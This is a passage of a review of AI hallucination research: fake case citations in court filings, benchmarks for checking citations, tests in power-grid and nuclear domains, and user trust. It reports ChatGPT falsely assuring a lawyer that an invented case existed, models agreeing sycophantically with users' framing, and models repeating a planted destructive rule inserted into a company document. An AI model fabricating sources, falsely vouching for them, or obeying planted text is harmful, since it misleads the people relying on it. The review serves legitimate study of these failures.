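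One of the cases ChatGPT invented was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339, supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The citation has the right form, but that page is part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different court. ChatGPT attributed the opinion to three real judges, one of whom sits on another appeals court. The text starts with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to an Anish Varghese who was denied boarding on an overbooked flight by the airline. It cites several other cases that do not exist, and some real ones for points that are not in them. *Petersen v. Iran Air*, another case ChatGPT invented, cites itself as precedent.

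Schwartz could not appear in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases it cited. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight and said he could not find the ninth.

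By then, Schwartz had looked for *Varghese* and failed to find it. He testified that he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, because it had not occurred to him that ChatGPT could make up a case. He also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and the reply was that the case existed and was on both Westlaw and LexisNexis.

Schwartz gave conflicting accounts of when he asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. His first affidavit suggested that ChatGPT's assurance had misled him before he submitted the cases. In a later declaration, he wrote that he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith.

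Asking ChatGPT about the case was a poor check no matter when Schwartz did it, since a model that has invented a case can easily repeat the invention. Searching for the case was a good check and gave the right result, but Schwartz trusted ChatGPT more.

The lawyers first admitted on May 25 that ChatGPT had produced the cases. Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge falsely named as an author of the fake opinions. He penalized them partly for what they did after Avianca's warning, including LoDuca's false claim that he needed more time because he was on vacation. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

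### What the count of cases measures

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a similar decision eight days before *Mata*, in which a court suspected that a litigant without a lawyer had used AI to write a filing with several fake citations.

Both decisions are in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started in April 2025. It listed 149 decisions in early June 2025. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) put the total at 719 in January, and it reached 1,522 by the end of May. Vaquill (2026), a software vendor, found 2,184 on October 10, including 1,492 from the United States. The newest figure, 2,334, comes from Robert's November 23 article, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

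Each entry in Charlotin's database is a decision in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not usually enough, though Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions in which the use of AI remained an allegation. The database counts false quotations and misdescribed cases as well as invented ones.

Courts often infer the use of AI from the errors. Of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026, six name a tool, 39 list it as "Implied", and five list it as "Unidentified". Some of these errors may have been human, since people also invented citations before chatbots existed. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 court document that discusses an invented citation.

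The number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far in the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and does not consider hallucinated filings a major problem overall.

Part of the decline may be temporary. The database grew by about 1,615 entries between the January count and late November, but the four quarterly figures total only 1,390. The other 225 or so appear to be older decisions that Charlotin found later. If he also finds more decisions from recent months, the counts for the latest quarters will rise. Judges may also be writing less about a problem that has become familiar.

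Even so, the figures weaken Liu and colleagues' prediction that the problem would not correct itself. The researchers based it partly on a count of filings that was still growing, and partly on their finding that GPT-5.1 fabricated more citations than a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

These totals don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI or how many false citations go unnoticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the public sees a case only if someone caught the error and the court reported it. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with a false citation halved, the count would stay the same. Coverage also varies by country, and Charlotin considers his strongest for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists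 British cases separately. That list reached 100 in October, counting both suspected and confirmed cases.

### Who files them

Most of the people in the database had no lawyer. Hicks counts more than 800 decisions involving licensed lawyers, out of more than 2,000. UNC Law Library attributes about 60 percent of the 1,058 American cases in the database at the start of June 2026 to people representing themselves and 40 percent to attorneys.

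In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn looked up the firms involved in 114 American cases from the database, with decisions from June 2023 to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and public offices were lawyers working alone, and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The lawyers represented plaintiffs in 56 percent of the cases and defendants in 31 percent.

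Pfefferkorn's figures do not show that lawyers in small firms make such mistakes more often. She describes American legal practice as dominated by small firms and solo practitioners, and she did not compare her figures with these lawyers' share of all court filings. Her explanation is still plausible, because such lawyers have less time and fewer colleagues to check their work. The lawyers in *Mata* also lacked a Westlaw or LexisNexis account.

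The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was named in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three. These counts depend on how many lawyers use each product, so they can't be used to rank the products by reliability. The Westlaw and LexisNexis cases confirm that errors in tools sold to lawyers, which Magesh and colleagues measured in tests, also reach the courts.

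Pfefferkorn found another 160 American cases with self-represented litigants, or 58 percent of the total. Liu and colleagues note that these litigants are the least able to detect a false citation, because they often don't know that AI can invent one and cannot search the commercial databases. In Canada, a free public database covers all the country's courts, and one tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search".

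### Why similar errors bring different penalties

Five of the 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026 recorded a payment, and warnings were much more common. A selection from those entries shows how widely the consequences vary:

| Case | Who filed | False material | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiong v. Wofford*, federal court in California | Lawyer, with ChatGPT | Three invented cases | No sanction |
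| *Miller v. Regions Bank*, federal court in Alabama | Lawyer, with ChatGPT | Four false quotations | Disqualified from the case, and from the court for six months; referred to the bar |
| *Marriage of Haddock*, county court in Oklahoma | Lawyer | One invented case, one misdescribed | $22,749; referred to the bar; audit of the firm's knowledge base |
| *Guo v. Meade Motorcars*, appeals court in Ohio | Self-represented, with DeepSeek | Five invented cases | $100 |
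| *Sinkova v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration*, Federal Court of Canada | Self-represented | Six invented cases | Court struck the document from its record |

The penalty depends on more than the number of invented cases. Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that the seriousness of the error sets a baseline for the penalty. The lawyer's response often decides how severe the consequences become, and delay, concealment and blaming others all count against the lawyer. Judge Castel reasoned similarly in *Mata*.

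*Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, describes a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, in which a lawyer filed 23 fake citations, many of them after learning of the problem, and then told the court that 90 percent of the citations were accurate. The court imposed a $5,000 sanction for that misconduct. A federal judge imposed heavier sanctions in a Massachusetts insurance dispute, where a California attorney had relied on fictitious cases in three filings. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that the judge barred the attorney from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

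Lawyers can no longer expect much sympathy for not knowing that AI invents cases. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* recounts that when the Fifth Circuit disciplined an attorney in *Fletcher v. Experian* in February 2026, it pointed to the many news stories and training sessions on the subject. UNC Law Library cites *United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit decision also from 2026, as an example of an error by a research system that looks up its sources. The court held that lawyers must verify every citation whatever tool produced it, so paying for a legal product does not shift the responsibility to its seller. It also listed six steps for verifying citations.

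Some judges remain lenient. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a bankruptcy dispute in which a dissenting Seventh Circuit judge found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and even hallucinated citations in one brief and wanted sanctions. The majority only reminded the lawyer to take care.

### How false law gets into orders and databases

An invented case does more damage if a judge relies on it. A trial judge in Fresno, California, ruled for a man accused of abusing his son and included the man's bogus citations in her ruling, despite a warning about them. The California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling on May 28 in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026). *Calif. Panel Reverses Order For Citing Atty's Bogus Case Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals court found the judge had "without doubt" abused her discretion.

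Charlotin's database lists both a lawyer and a judge as users of AI in this case, but lists the tool only as "Implied". The judge may not have used AI herself, because she could have copied the citations from the man's filing. The appeal corrected the error, but only after the child's side had lost in the trial court and paid for an appeal or found someone to bring it.

A similar mistake occurred in a California case in which Joan Pablo Torres Campos sought shared custody of a dog after a domestic partnership ended. According to *A Plaintiff, a Defendant, and a Judge Walk Into an AI Trap*, an article by the law firm AALRR, the court's order relied partly on invented case law, and nobody noticed in time. James Mixon (2026), a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, calls this process *Citation Laundering* because a fake case looks more legitimate once it has appeared in a real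 legal document.

Legal research databases can spread fabricated opinions. Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order as a warning, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. UNC Law Library found that Westlaw and Lexis still added its full text to their databases and linked the citations inside it. Within a few days, the companies had replaced the searchable text with an image.

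Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice on decisions that discuss invented citations. By June 5, 2026, Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797. Both also try not to link the false citations, but they have sometimes linked one to a different, real case at the cited volume and page. Lexis is changing its system to prevent this.

These precautions seem to have worked for *Varghese*. Other courts have cited *Mata* more than 250 times, but UNC Law Library found only one that cited the fake case itself: the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher*, which mentioned it to explain the danger. However, *Varghese* is the most famous invented case, so it is weak evidence about obscure ones that no judge has identified as fake.

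### The burden on courts

A person can generate a false citation in seconds, but proving that the case does not exist takes several searches. Liu and colleagues explain that when the filer does not check, opposing lawyers, the judge and the judge's clerks must do the searches. They quote judges who call this work an "enormous waste of judicial resources". The dissenting judge in the Seventh Circuit case also complained that the errors made the court's work harder than it should have been.

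The work of checking citations can grow even if models make fewer mistakes. In the drafting experiment by Liu and colleagues, newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document and chose less famous cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had itself been cited about 500 times, compared with 105 times for one GPT-4o model. Lesser-known cases may suit a client's argument better, but they are harder to verify.

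Castel listed other harms in *Mata*, including that a client may lose because the lawyer relied on fake cases instead of real ones, and that judges' reputations may suffer for opinions they never wrote. He also feared that invented cases would make people more cynical about lawyers and courts, and that someone might defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity.

These are a judge's expectations, and nobody in these cases measured whether trust in filings had fallen. Some courts have still stopped assuming that citations are accurate. According to UNC Law Library, the Florida Supreme Court changed its rules in May 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and that they cite them accurately. In federal court, signing a filing already implied this duty, but the Florida rule states it explicitly.

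### Whether models can catch false citations

Liu and colleagues built a test, LePhantomCite, to find out whether AI could do some of this checking. They took 1,000 excerpts from their collection of older appeal briefs and inserted errors into half of them. There were five kinds of error: cases that do not exist, names that do not match the citation, wrong page numbers within a case, altered quotations, and false descriptions of what a court decided. Another 300 items came from model answers Dahl and colleagues had collected.

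The researchers gave most of the models search tools and up to 30 steps to check each excerpt. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software. The table shows two measures because a checker can find more errors just by flagging more passages.

| System | Errors found (recall) | Flags that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without tools | 58% | 37% |
| GPT-5 with tools | 84% | 41% |
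| Gemini 2.5 Flash with tools | 67% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 63% | 76% |

GPT-5 missed the fewest errors, but more than half of its warnings were false alarms. That share would probably be higher for real briefs, because about a quarter of the citations in the test were false, far more than in most filings. If the models wrongly flagged genuine citations at the same rate as in the test, a brief with 50 genuine citations and one false one would produce roughly 20 false alarms from GPT-5 and three from Claude. These estimates are rough because some flags concerned quotations or descriptions rather than whole citations.

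Most of the models with tools found over 80 percent of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names, which are the errors that embarrassed the lawyers in *Mata*. GPT-5 also found 95 percent of the altered quotations and 83 percent of the false descriptions, but only 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. Much of that weakness arose because about a fifth of the opinions the models retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, which often appear only in Westlaw and LexisNexis.

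The inserted errors differ from those that models make on their own. The researchers gave nonexistent cases implausible volume and page numbers, whereas a model tends to write believable ones. They altered quotations by replacing only a word or two with synonyms, which is probably harder to spot than a sentence a chatbot made up entirely.

A second benchmark, PARCEL, tests how well models read a decision without having to search for it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models the full text of a decision by New York's highest court and a one-line claim about it, then asked whether the decision supported the claim, contradicted it or did not contain the information. The 3,396 claims imitate the short explanations that lawyers put in parentheses after a citation.

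The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 97 percent of the time. For a lawyer, the most dangerous mistake is to accept a false claim as supported, and the models did this more often when the information was missing than when the decision contradicted the claim:

| Model | Contradicted claims accepted | Missing claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
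| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |
| All seven models | 4.3% | 15.4% |

The hardest claims involved a precedent that was relevant to the subject but absent from the decision. The models classified 72 percent of these correctly on average, with Llama at 24 percent and Gemini at 95 percent.

The test's design may partly explain Gemini's lead. Demir and Canbaz used the same model to collect examples from real briefs, and it seems to have written the test claims too. Some of the labels are also very strict. One decision refers to a violation of New York's traffic law by section number, and the claim describes the offense as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident. The description is accurate, but the test treats it as missing because the decision never uses those words. At least six of the seven models accepted the claim, and many lawyers would too.

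Only eight of the 3,396 claims fooled all seven models, so comparing the verdicts of several models could catch many of the remaining errors. The high scores also depend on having the right opinion to read, which the agents in LePhantomCite often struggled to obtain. A practical checker would first look up the citation and then compare the claim with the full text. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, offers a free tool that can do the first step by matching citations against a collection of more than 18 million.

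Neither benchmark tests for real cases that a later court has overturned. A lawyer can find those with a citator, a service that tracks how later decisions treat a case, but the established citators require a paid subscription, and Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks adds that some harmful errors involve no false citation, such as conceding a point the client could have won, and that catching them takes a lawyer who knows the case.

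## Energy questions on power grids, nuclear plants and company documents

Answers about power grids can be harder to check than court cases, which anyone can look up by citation. A grid answer is more often a number, or a judgment that a piece of equipment is safe to run, and checking it can require simulating the whole network. Researchers have also tested models less on energy questions than on legal ones, and most of the energy tests don't separate invented facts from calculation errors.

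### A false report about a power line

PS-HalluBench, the set of 200 power-system questions that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote by hand, relies on three basic terms. A bus is a point where lines, generators and customers connect, such as a substation. A network's topology is the map of which buses its lines join. An operating limit is a bound that voltages and equipment have to stay within. *Grid-Mind* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes software that normally accepts voltages between 95 and 105 percent of nominal and line loading up to 100 percent of rating. When it simulates an equipment failure, it accepts voltages between 90 and 110 percent and loading up to 110 percent.

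One question is how much temporary generation Bus 7 needs in a network of ten buses where the line between Bus 7 and Bus 10 is out of service. An unreliable report suggests that Bus 7 is cut off from the main grid. If customers at Bus 7 use 20 megawatts but a second line still connects it to Bus 6, it needs no temporary generation. A model that relies on the report could correctly calculate that Bus 7 would need 20 megawatts if it were isolated and still give the wrong answer.

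Ten models answered every question once, without search, code or a calculation program. The prompts did not encourage them to abstain or to question what they were told. Two of the researchers graded the final answers without knowing which model wrote them, and agreed on 97.85 percent before discussing the rest. The table shows the share of correct answers. The column for small models, calculated from the published scores, covers the six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters.

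| Category (40 questions each) | Task | All ten models | Six small models | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Compute a value or find the best site for a generator | 31.0% | 18% | 60.0% |
| Topology | Name the buses that connect to a given bus | 30.0% | 19% | 70.0% |
| Operating limits | Find every limit that the network breaks | 21.75% | 13% | 62.5% |
| False premises | Judge a statement before relying on it | 55.25% | 39% | 87.5% |
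| Missing information | Answer only if the question gives enough detail | 58.75% | 44% | 87.5% |
| All 200 questions | | 39.35% | 27% | 73.5% |

The overall figure of 39.35 percent depends heavily on which models were tested, since the six small ones averaged 27 percent and the other four 58.5 percent. GPT-5.4 was the best in every category, and OpenAI has since released stronger models that Chowdhury and colleagues did not test. The average is therefore of little use to an electricity company choosing a model today.

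### How many of the failures are fabrications

The categories of PS-HalluBench allow a rough separation of fabrications from other errors. The ten models gave 1,213 wrong answers in 2,000 attempts, which divide as follows:

| Type of question | Wrong answers | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical problems and operating limits | 589 | 800 |
| Network connections | 280 | 400 |
| False premises | 145 | 320 |
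| Questions without enough information | 123 | 210 |
| True premises and answerable questions | 76 | 270 |

Almost half the failures are in the first row, where a model can have all the relevant facts right and still get the arithmetic wrong. Engineering software finds the voltages in a network by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly until the power flows balance. A model without a calculation tool has to do this in text. It fails a numerical question if its result is more than 2 percent off, or if it picks any set of generator sites other than the best one.

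Checking operating limits is harder still, because the model often has to calculate the state of the network before comparing it with the limits. An answer fails if it misses one violation, reports one that does not exist or names the wrong component. This helps explain why the category had the lowest score, 21.75 percent. An operator might act on a false report of an overload, but the score doesn't show how often the models made one.

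The topology questions have more to do with fabrication. Thirty of the 40 ask about standard IEEE test systems, which are published sample networks that engineers use to compare methods. For these, the model has to remember which buses connect. Stating that a line joins two buses when the published network has no such line is much like inventing a page number for a court case. The other ten questions supply the connections. GPT-5.4 was right on 63 percent of the questions that relied on memory and 90 percent of those that supplied the connections.

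The clearest evidence of fabrication comes from the 21 questions that lack a necessary detail, such as the one about a power line that omits the phase angles. The models responded correctly to only 41.43 percent of these, compared with 77.89 percent of the 19 questions in the same category that gave enough information. Most of the time, then, the models drew a conclusion despite the missing detail.

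The 36-point gap is less precise than it looks. The gap is between two different sets of questions, one of which may be harder, whereas Sadi and colleagues compared two versions of the same question. There were only 21 unanswerable questions, so the true figure for them could plausibly lie between 30 and 53 percent. The best model, GPT-5.4, did much better than the average. It made five errors in the whole category, so it must have handled at least 16 of the 21 unanswerable questions correctly.

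### Adding a solver or a network map

If a model fails because it calculates badly, a calculation program should help. Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on 40 new problems about where to place one to three small generators on a local network. The aim was to minimize a score that combines the power lost in the lines with the deviation of each voltage *V*ᵢ from its nominal value of 1:

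*J* = *P*(loss) + 3 Σ (|*V*ᵢ| − 1)²

GPT-5.4 proposed placements, and a solver computed the voltages, losses and broken limits for each. The solver evaluated at most ten placements per problem. In the one-round version, GPT-5.4 proposed all ten at once. In the five-round version, it proposed two at a time and received the results before proposing the next two. For comparison, the researchers also let three simple programs use the solver.

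| Method | Found the best placement | Average gap from the best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 alone | 20% | 9.4% |
| Random search with solver | 23% | 8.9% |
| Step-by-step search with solver | 35% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, one round | 42.5% | 11.0% |
| Fixed rule with solver | 55% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, two rounds | 55% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with solver, five rounds | 70% | 2.9% |

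The rise from 20 to 42.5 percent may come partly from having ten tries instead of one. The further rise to 70 percent is better evidence that feedback helps, because the number of tries stayed the same. But GPT-5.4 took a median of more than seven minutes per problem in the five-round version, while the simple programs took a few hundredths of a second. To find the reference answers, the researchers used a computer to try every possible placement, of which there were at most 2,278. An engineer could solve problems of this size the same way, without a language model.

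Giving the model facts helped more than giving it a calculator. When the researchers repeated the 40 topology questions and gave GPT-5.4 the verified connections, its score rose from 28 to 39 correct answers. It corrected 11 errors and made no new ones. This resembles retrieval-augmented generation with a perfect search, since someone had already picked the right document. Operators in a real control room would also need to know that the connections are current, because opening a switch changes the topology.

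Grid-Mind, Shamseldein's software for deciding whether a new power plant can connect to the grid, also uses a solver. To keep the language model from making up a figure, Grid-Mind sends any question about capacity straight to a simulation. The simulation tests the middle of a range, keeps the half that must contain the limit, and repeats, so nine steps narrow a 500-megawatt range to less than one megawatt. The software also prompts the user for missing inputs and attaches a warning if an answer contains numbers not supported by a tool.

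These safeguards still depend on the language model to choose the right tool for other requests. In a test of 50 scenarios, DeepSeek-V3 chose the right tool 84 percent of the time.

Error rates can be far lower when a model does one narrow job with current data. *GridAnchor* (2026) describes a simulated grid in which several AI agents exchange messages. A small language model that gives operating instructions sent a hallucinated message in 0.38 percent of steps. Most of these messages misstated how much the model's own action would cut generation.

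The demand-forecasting agent exceeded the permitted error on only 0.46 percent of its claims, but its messages contained many claims, so 17.3 percent of the messages included at least one such error. Long legal answers show the same effect. More than a third of the hallucinated instructions from another agent repeated an error in the forecast.

### Nuclear engineering

*NuclearQAv2* (Yuchi, Kucer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,239 questions drawn from a nuclear engineering textbook. The questions ask for a yes-or-no judgment, a number, or a short term such as "isotopes". The paper does not mention giving the models search or calculation tools. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models.

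| Model | Yes or no (750) | Number (206) | Short term (283) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 72% | 81% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 47% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 3% | 52% |

These scores measure knowledge and calculation rather than a tendency to make things up. The instructions for the yes-or-no questions require one of the two answers, so a model that lacks the knowledge has to guess. Guessing would be right about half the time, but Mistral 7B scored well below that. Part of its low score may come from failing to put answers in the required format.

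The numerical questions have a much looser standard than those in PS-HalluBench. An answer counts as correct if it is within 15 percent of the reference. By that rule, the false heating value of 28.0 million Btu per ton for coal coke would pass, because it is only 13 percent too high.

A wide margin does suit some questions. One question is how much natural uranium is needed to make enriched fuel containing 1 kilogram of uranium-235, and the expected answer is 200 kilograms. The true amount depends on how much uranium-235 the enrichment plant leaves in its waste, which the question does not specify. For fuel enriched to 3 percent, the answer is about 183 kilograms if the waste contains 0.2 percent and about 219 if it contains 0.3 percent. The margin is wide enough to count both as correct despite the missing detail.

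In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) looked for simple ways to tell when an answer is unreliable. At Idaho National Laboratory, a US government center for nuclear research, they asked the laboratory's own assistant each question in three different wordings. The assistant had the same training data as GPT-4o and did not look anything up.

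One question was about the stiffness of Inconel 690, an alloy used in nuclear fuel components. The assistant gave answers of 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals at 2,000 °F, and no answer mentioned temperature. When the researchers asked which factor mattered most, the assistant immediately named temperature, though it had not pointed out that the original question left it unspecified.

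Comparing the answers would not have revealed the problem. Lybeck and colleagues measured similarity with a method that counts shared words, and two of the answers came out 95 percent alike because they differed only in the number, which was all the question asked for. Semantic entropy would probably have distinguished between the numbers, but three identical answers could still all have left out the temperature.

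Agreement was also misleading on a question about how stress affects control room operators. All three answers stated that stress slows people down. Lybeck and colleagues point out that acute stress can sometimes make operators faster but more error-prone. None of the answers mentioned this possibility, although it matters for safety.

When the researchers asked the same assistant for the top five publications on "micro reactors", it listed four books and some journals. One of the books does not appear to exist, and another was edited by people other than the author the assistant named. The assistant also seems to have answered the wrong question. In the nuclear industry, a microreactor is a very small nuclear reactor, but the listed books are about miniature equipment for chemical reactions.

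Lybeck and colleagues quote a hallucination rate of 1.5 percent for GPT-4o, from a leaderboard by the company Vectara. It measures how often a model adds unsupported details when summarizing a supplied document. That rate is little guide to accuracy in naming books from memory, a task in which two of the four titles were wrong.

### A model trained on energy texts

An energy company might expect a model trained on its own field to make fewer mistakes. In *Towards EnergyGPT*, Chebbi and Kolade (2025) further trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 40,000 scientific papers and other energy texts. Training changed all of the model's parameters in the SFT version and only a small set of added parameters in the LoRA version. Both versions answered questions without looking anything up.

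The extra training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 73 percent to 86 percent for SFT and 89 percent for LoRA. On open questions, SFT raised human raters' scores for factual and technical quality from 3.83 to 4.76 out of 10. It raised their scores for communication about twice as much, from 4.26 to 6.17. LoRA's communication score also rose, but its small factual gain could be due to chance. A reader who judges an answer by its clarity would therefore overestimate how much more reliable the new models are.

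Chebbi and Kolade asked all three models how much energy the world used in 2022. SFT's answer was "around 5.6 trillion TWh" (terawatt-hours), up from 4.8 trillion the year before. International statistics put the total at roughly 170,000 TWh of primary energy, so SFT's figure was more than 30 million times too high. The answer still cited the International Energy Agency and included advice to consult official reports for precise figures.

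Of the other two answers, LoRA's was 20,000 TWh, which is about an eighth of the true total and closer to the world's use of electricity alone. Few readers would find that figure odd, so it could do more damage than the absurd one. The original model left a placeholder instead of a number, which was useless as an answer, but readers could at least see that the number was missing.

Another reply shows how a model can fill a list by continuing a pattern. Asked for the efficiencies of the latest perovskite solar cells certified in 2023, LoRA listed ten universities. From the second entry on, the efficiencies fall in exact steps of 0.2 percentage points, from 24.8 to 23.2 percent. Nine separate laboratories would be very unlikely to get such evenly spaced results.

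Chebbi and Kolade chose these replies as examples of failure, so the replies do not show how often the models fabricate figures. They attribute many of the errors to the original model, which is small by current standards, and recommend adding document search and checks on units and numerical ranges. Even a crude range check would have caught the 5.6 trillion figure, though probably not the 20,000.

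### "Shall" and "should" in company rules

A model that has the right document can still change the document's meaning. In *Shall be machined*, Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues from the University of Bergen and Equinor studied this problem using the internal rules of Equinor, the Norwegian energy company. The rules cover subjects from valves to record keeping. In them, "shall" marks a requirement that staff may not ignore without a permit, while "should" marks a recommendation. The researchers wrote 60 cases, each with a question, a passage from the rules, a strictly correct answer and a tempting answer that is slightly wrong.

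One passage states that all surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined", meaning finished to a precise shape with a cutting tool. A worker asks, "What should we do with forged piston surfaces?" The answer that they "should be machined" sounds right but is unfaithful to the passage, because the company's definitions make "shall" an obligation and "should" only advice. A hurried reader could easily miss the difference.

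The models tended to follow the wording of the question even when the passage was stricter. In one case, the passage had the words "is obliged to sign" for a form that an engineer completes after repairing a leak, while the question was about what engineers "should" do. Garigliotti and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano eight versions of the prompt, some with the company's definitions and some with an instruction to prefer the passage or the stricter action. With six versions, the model still answered with "should". It wrote "must" only when the prompt combined a general instruction to prefer the stricter action with a reminder that "shall" is stricter than "should".

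The model also made the opposite error. When asked "Do I need to document my testing practices for my software?", it often began with "Yes", although the passage only recommends documenting them. In both cases, the user's assumption that something was optional or compulsory shaped the answer. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy.

A model that readily relies on the text it is given can also repeat a harmful instruction. The researchers inserted into a passage a false rule that engineers who repair a device must then destroy it and all the tools they used. GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano both repeated the instruction. Without any passage, GPT-5-nano replied that it did not know the company's procedure, and GPT-4.1-nano gave sensible general advice. The false document therefore made the answers much worse, although correct documents had improved them.

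Garigliotti and colleagues hoped that a model's own confidence score, from 0 to 100, would separate correct answers from tempting ones, but the differences were small. In three of the four tests where models had the passage, they scored the correct answer an average of 0 to 2.5 points higher than the tempting one. In the fourth, GPT-5-nano scored the tempting answer slightly higher. A cutoff based on such scores would be little use to a worker on an oil platform.

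The study gives examples of models weakening a rule but does not report how often this happened. It mainly used two of OpenAI's smallest models, and larger ones may better follow distinctions such as "shall" versus "should". However, GPT-4o, the only larger model in the study, wrote "should be machined" in one case while quoting "shall be machined" in its explanation.

### Why so few incidents are public

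Documented cases in which a false answer affected an energy decision are very rare. Investigators do not seem to have traced any well-documented power cut or plant accident to one. The closest known case concerns a proposed wind farm in Queensland, Australia, and the false answer's effect on the decision is unclear.

Rainforest Reserves Australia, a charity that campaigns against renewable energy projects, sent submissions to several government inquiries. Pam (2025), in *Queensland anti-renewables group cited nonexistent papers in inquiry submissions using AI*, reposted a Guardian Australia investigation into the submissions. The investigation found that they named government authorities and a wind farm that do not exist, and cited scientific articles that the supposed publisher said it had never published.

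One of the submissions opposed Moonlight Range, a $1 billion wind farm that the Queensland government later refused. RenewEconomy's *Sloppy misleading and funded by whom* reports that the charity's campaign against the project took up much of a Senate hearing on misinformation. According to e-mc2.gr's *Climate-sceptic IPA refuses to reveal funders in fiery Senate inquiry*, a senator told the charity that seven of the submission's 15 references appeared to be "completely fabricated". The charity defended its use of AI to write more than 100 submissions.

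In the Queensland Parliament, opposition politician Mellish (2025) accused the deputy premier of cancelling the wind farm on the basis of fake submissions. He mentioned a report by a "Queensland Environment Protection Agency", which does not exist, and another on contamination at a wind farm in Oakey, a town with no wind farm nearby. False references clearly entered the debate, but the evidence does not show that they changed the outcome.

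The charity also used AI in its submission to the Senate inquiry on misinformation. The Australian National University article *Fake news on everything from whales to wind farms* cites this as an example of AI-generated false content.

These errors came to light for much the same reasons as those in court filings. The submissions were public, the references were easy to look up, and journalists and political opponents had a motive to check them. In court, the other side's lawyers have that motive in every case, and a judge who finds a false citation often describes it in a published decision, which lets Charlotin add it to his database.

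The short list of public incidents is weak evidence that chatbot errors are rare in energy work, because most of that work happens inside companies. If a colleague notices that a chatbot gave the wrong valve rating, they correct it and nobody else hears about it. An unnoticed wrong figure in a calculation looks the same as a human slip, and an investigator may never ask whether a model produced it. Garigliotti and colleagues began their study because of what Equinor's researchers had seen when employees used the company's internal tools, but do not report how many wrong answers those employees received.

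## What users say after meeting a false answer

Someone who finds that a chatbot has given them a wrong valve rating or an invented court case can stop using it, check its next answer, or carry on as before. Companies rarely publish how their employees respond to such errors, so much of the evidence comes from asking people. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations had affected their trust.

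### What 192 users reported

Ryser and colleagues recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email, and ran the survey online in December 2024 and January 2025. About a quarter were students, and 79 percent used language models at least weekly. Five people had never used one and only explained why. The other 187 received four multiple-choice and 11 open questions about their experience with ChatGPT, including whether they knew about hallucinations, had noticed any, and trusted the model less as a result. They also saw an example of a hallucination. One researcher sorted the written answers into categories that they refined along the way, and another checked the sorting.

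Of these participants, 49 percent said their trust had not changed, 20 percent reported a small loss and 31 percent a significant one. Ryser and colleagues conclude that hallucinations did not cause a general loss of trust and that people adjusted their trust to the situation. That reading is generous, since 51 percent reported a loss.

People could also answer "unchanged" for very different reasons. In the same survey, 18 percent said they had never encountered a hallucination and 14 percent weren't sure, so many participants may have had no bad experience to react to. Someone who distrusted ChatGPT from the start could report no change too. One participant wrote of having been "very skeptical from the beginning".

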